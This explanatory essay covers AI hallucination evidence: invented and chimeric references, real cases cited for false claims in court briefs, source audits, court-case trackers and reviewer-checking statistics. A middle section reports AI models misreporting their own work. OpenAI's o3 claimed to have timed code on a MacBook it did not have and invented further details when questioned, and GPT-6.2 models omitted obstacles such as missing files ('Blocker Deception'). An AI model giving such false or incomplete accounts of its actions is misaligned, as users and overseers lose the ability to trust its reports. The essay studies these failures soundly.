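A reference follows a strict pattern of names, title, venue, year and page numbers. A model has seen millions of examples and can fill in each part with something typical of the subject. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes the invented references as correctly formatted and nearly indistinguishable from real ones without an independent check. Because models reproduce the pattern well, readers can't reliably tell from a reference's appearance whether the paper exists, and have to look for it elsewhere.

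One fabricated citation in the NeurIPS papers is for an article on event cameras, supposedly from a 2023 signal-processing conference. It lists four authors with common surnames, a plausible technical title, and page numbers. Nothing in it looks odd, but the conference published no such paper, as a search for the title would show in seconds.

Other invented references contain enough real details to pass a quick search. İlter calls these chimeric references because they combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. For example, one survey cites a real paper called Self-Refine with its correct preprint number, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Anyone who looks up the number finds a paper called Self-Refine and may stop checking. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine chimeric references, so İlter had to find the rest by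 reading the entries.

A reference can also be real but fail to support the claim. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware dispute in which the defendants pointed out invented quotations in the other side's brief. A day later, the lawyer responsible admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without checking the references, and submitted a new version. It removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Looking up the case names would not have revealed the problem because the cases were real.

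| Fault | Quickest check that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The paper or case doesn't exist | Search for the exact title |
| The link leads to a different paper | Open it and compare the titles |
| The paper exists, but the authors or title are altered | Compare every detail with the official record |
| The source is real but doesn't support the claim | Read the relevant passage |

The last fault matters most for chatbots that search the web, because they normally link to pages that exist. *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports on an audit of 1,826 citations that the search service Perplexity gave for facts about technology companies. For 34.7% of them, the page either wouldn't open or contained none of the figures cited. A page that won't open may still have supported the claim, so this isn't the rate at which Perplexity invents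 facts. But it does mean that a link by itself is weak evidence.

### Claims to have run or checked something

A model can also report actions it never took. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to run it. According to a summary on SegmentFault, o3 once said it had measured a program's running time outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. It said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory, gave the macOS and Python versions, and said that no other heavy programs were running.

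These details make the account convincing because a careful engineer would record them, but o3 had no laptop. When the testers questioned such claims, o3 often made up more details to defend them. In one conversation, they asked for a random prime number, and o3 made up the steps it claimed to have taken, then made excuses for the errors. These inventions may be partly because OpenAI's models at the time did not, by default, have access to their reasoning from earlier turns. When someone asked how o3 had obtained a number, it may have had no record of its reasoning.

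Transluce found similar behaviour in other OpenAI models, including o1 and o3-mini. But its researchers were looking for false claims, so their examples show that the models could make such claims, not how often ordinary users encountered them.

Recent evidence from developers is better in this respect because they run models on a known number of tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The flags covered misbehaviour in general, so the improvement may not apply to false reports.

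In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its safety tests, discusses these omissions under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced them.

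The size of the change is harder to judge from press coverage. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a report that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but notes that the headline doesn't name the comparison model. A doubling also means little without the original rate, because going from 1% to 2% is a much smaller problem than going from 30% to 60%.

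An omitted obstacle is probably harder to notice than an invented action. In the planted-error experiments, people reported 39% of missing steps but two-thirds of invented details. A user who reads "I updated the sales report" can't tell from the sentence that the model never found the March figures. Owen advises running the tests oneself and reading the code changes, which checks the work rather than the model's description of it.

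### How often people check

A company that runs a chatbot could get the most direct evidence by logging how often users open a cited source or expand the panel that contains the reasoning summary. None of the audits above recorded either. In the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, most participants never opened a link, but people may behave differently when they need the answer. Researchers could not tell from a log of opened panels whether anyone read the text or noticed a mistake in it.

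People's own accounts suggest that many don't check. Xu, Qiu and colleagues surveyed researchers and received 94 usable responses, 87.2% of them from people who used AI tools in their work. Among authors, 41.5% admitted copying reference entries into their papers without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. The true shares may well be higher, since people usually have a reason to present themselves as careful. But the sample is small, and copying an entry from a publisher's website is much less risky than copying one from a chatbot.

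The published record allows a rough comparison between what reviewers say and what they catch. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the inventions were still there. Suppose three reviewers read each paper, and a reviewer who checks thoroughly always catches an invented reference. If 23.3% of reviewers check thoroughly, as the survey implies, then

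share of inventions that survive = (1 − 0.233)³ ≈ 45%

For 85.3% of invented references to survive, each reviewer would have to catch only about 5% of them. Either reviewers check less than they say, or checks they consider thorough often miss invented references. The comparison is imperfect because the survey mostly concerned computing, while the preprints were in biology. The published versions also exclude any papers that reviewers rejected because of their references, which makes the survival rate look higher. Still, these factors would have to be large to explain the gap.

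Zhao and colleagues also estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. This is weaker evidence, because the moderators don't set out to check references. Rejected papers contain more invented references than accepted ones, but this is probably because papers with careless references tend to have other faults.

Checking references by hand also takes a lot of time. Sixteen people in Xu, Qiu and colleagues' team needed about a month to examine 2,530 suspicious references, of which 739 were invalid. An author with 40 references has a much easier task, and should already have read most of them.

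### What a rising case count can show

The court cases are the most widely reported evidence, but they can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings contain text from an AI. The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented case × share of those that somebody catches and records

The example below uses made-up numbers for two successive years.

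| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Share with an invented case | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with an invented case | 200 | 400 |
| Share caught and recorded | 10% | 30% |
| Recorded cases | 20 | 120 |
| Cases nobody caught | 180 | 280 |

The recorded count of faulty filings rises sixfold, although the error rate halves. The actual number of faulty filings doubles, so the courts do have a bigger problem, but it grows far less than the recorded count. Most faulty filings go unrecorded in both years.

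AI use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is far too small to explain the growth in cases by itself, but the percentages don't measure how many more filings each person wrote with AI.

Better detection could also explain why Charlotin's count rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in December. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts this, because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That objection is reasonable if detection means searching old judgments, but judges and opposing lawyers mostly check filings while a case is in progress. If they became more suspicious in 2025, they would catch more new fabrications without going back to old ones.

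A falling count is just as hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and believes there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

Some of the decline may come from delays in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, so the other 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. But the database contained only 690 cases in mid-December 2025. Unless courts issued about 250 such rulings in the last two weeks of that year, Charlotin added many of the older cases months later. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way, though perhaps not enough to reverse the decline.

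According to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), 1,116 of the 1,600 cases in the database in June came from the United States. Charlotin finds it easier to get information from American courts, so the high count doesn't necessarily mean that American lawyers and litigants are more careless.

Trackers also differ in what they include. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, which the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found by searching judgments. That count covers any undisclosed use of AI or other problem with it. In one case, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

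Some entries may not involve AI. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal, State v. Smith. The lawyer couldn't explain them but denied using generative AI for the section they appeared in, and the court didn't determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, listed the case as an AI incident anyway.

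Tests of legal software give error rates for the tools, but not for court filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which research tools that retrieve real documents hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The share of these errors that reaches a court depends on what people ask and how many mistakes they remove first. Error rates in tests and in finished work can differ greatly. In Xu, Qiu and colleagues' tests, models invented between 14% and 95% of the references they generated, while only 0.03% of those in the published papers were invalid, partly because authors found most of their references in other ways.

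To measure how often court filings contain invented cases, researchers would need to draw filings at random and look up every case cited, whether or not anyone had complained. If 10 of 1,000 filings contained an invented case, the rate would be about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. Repeating this each year would show whether the rate was rising. Looking up the cases would still miss errors like the one in Delaware unless somebody also read them.
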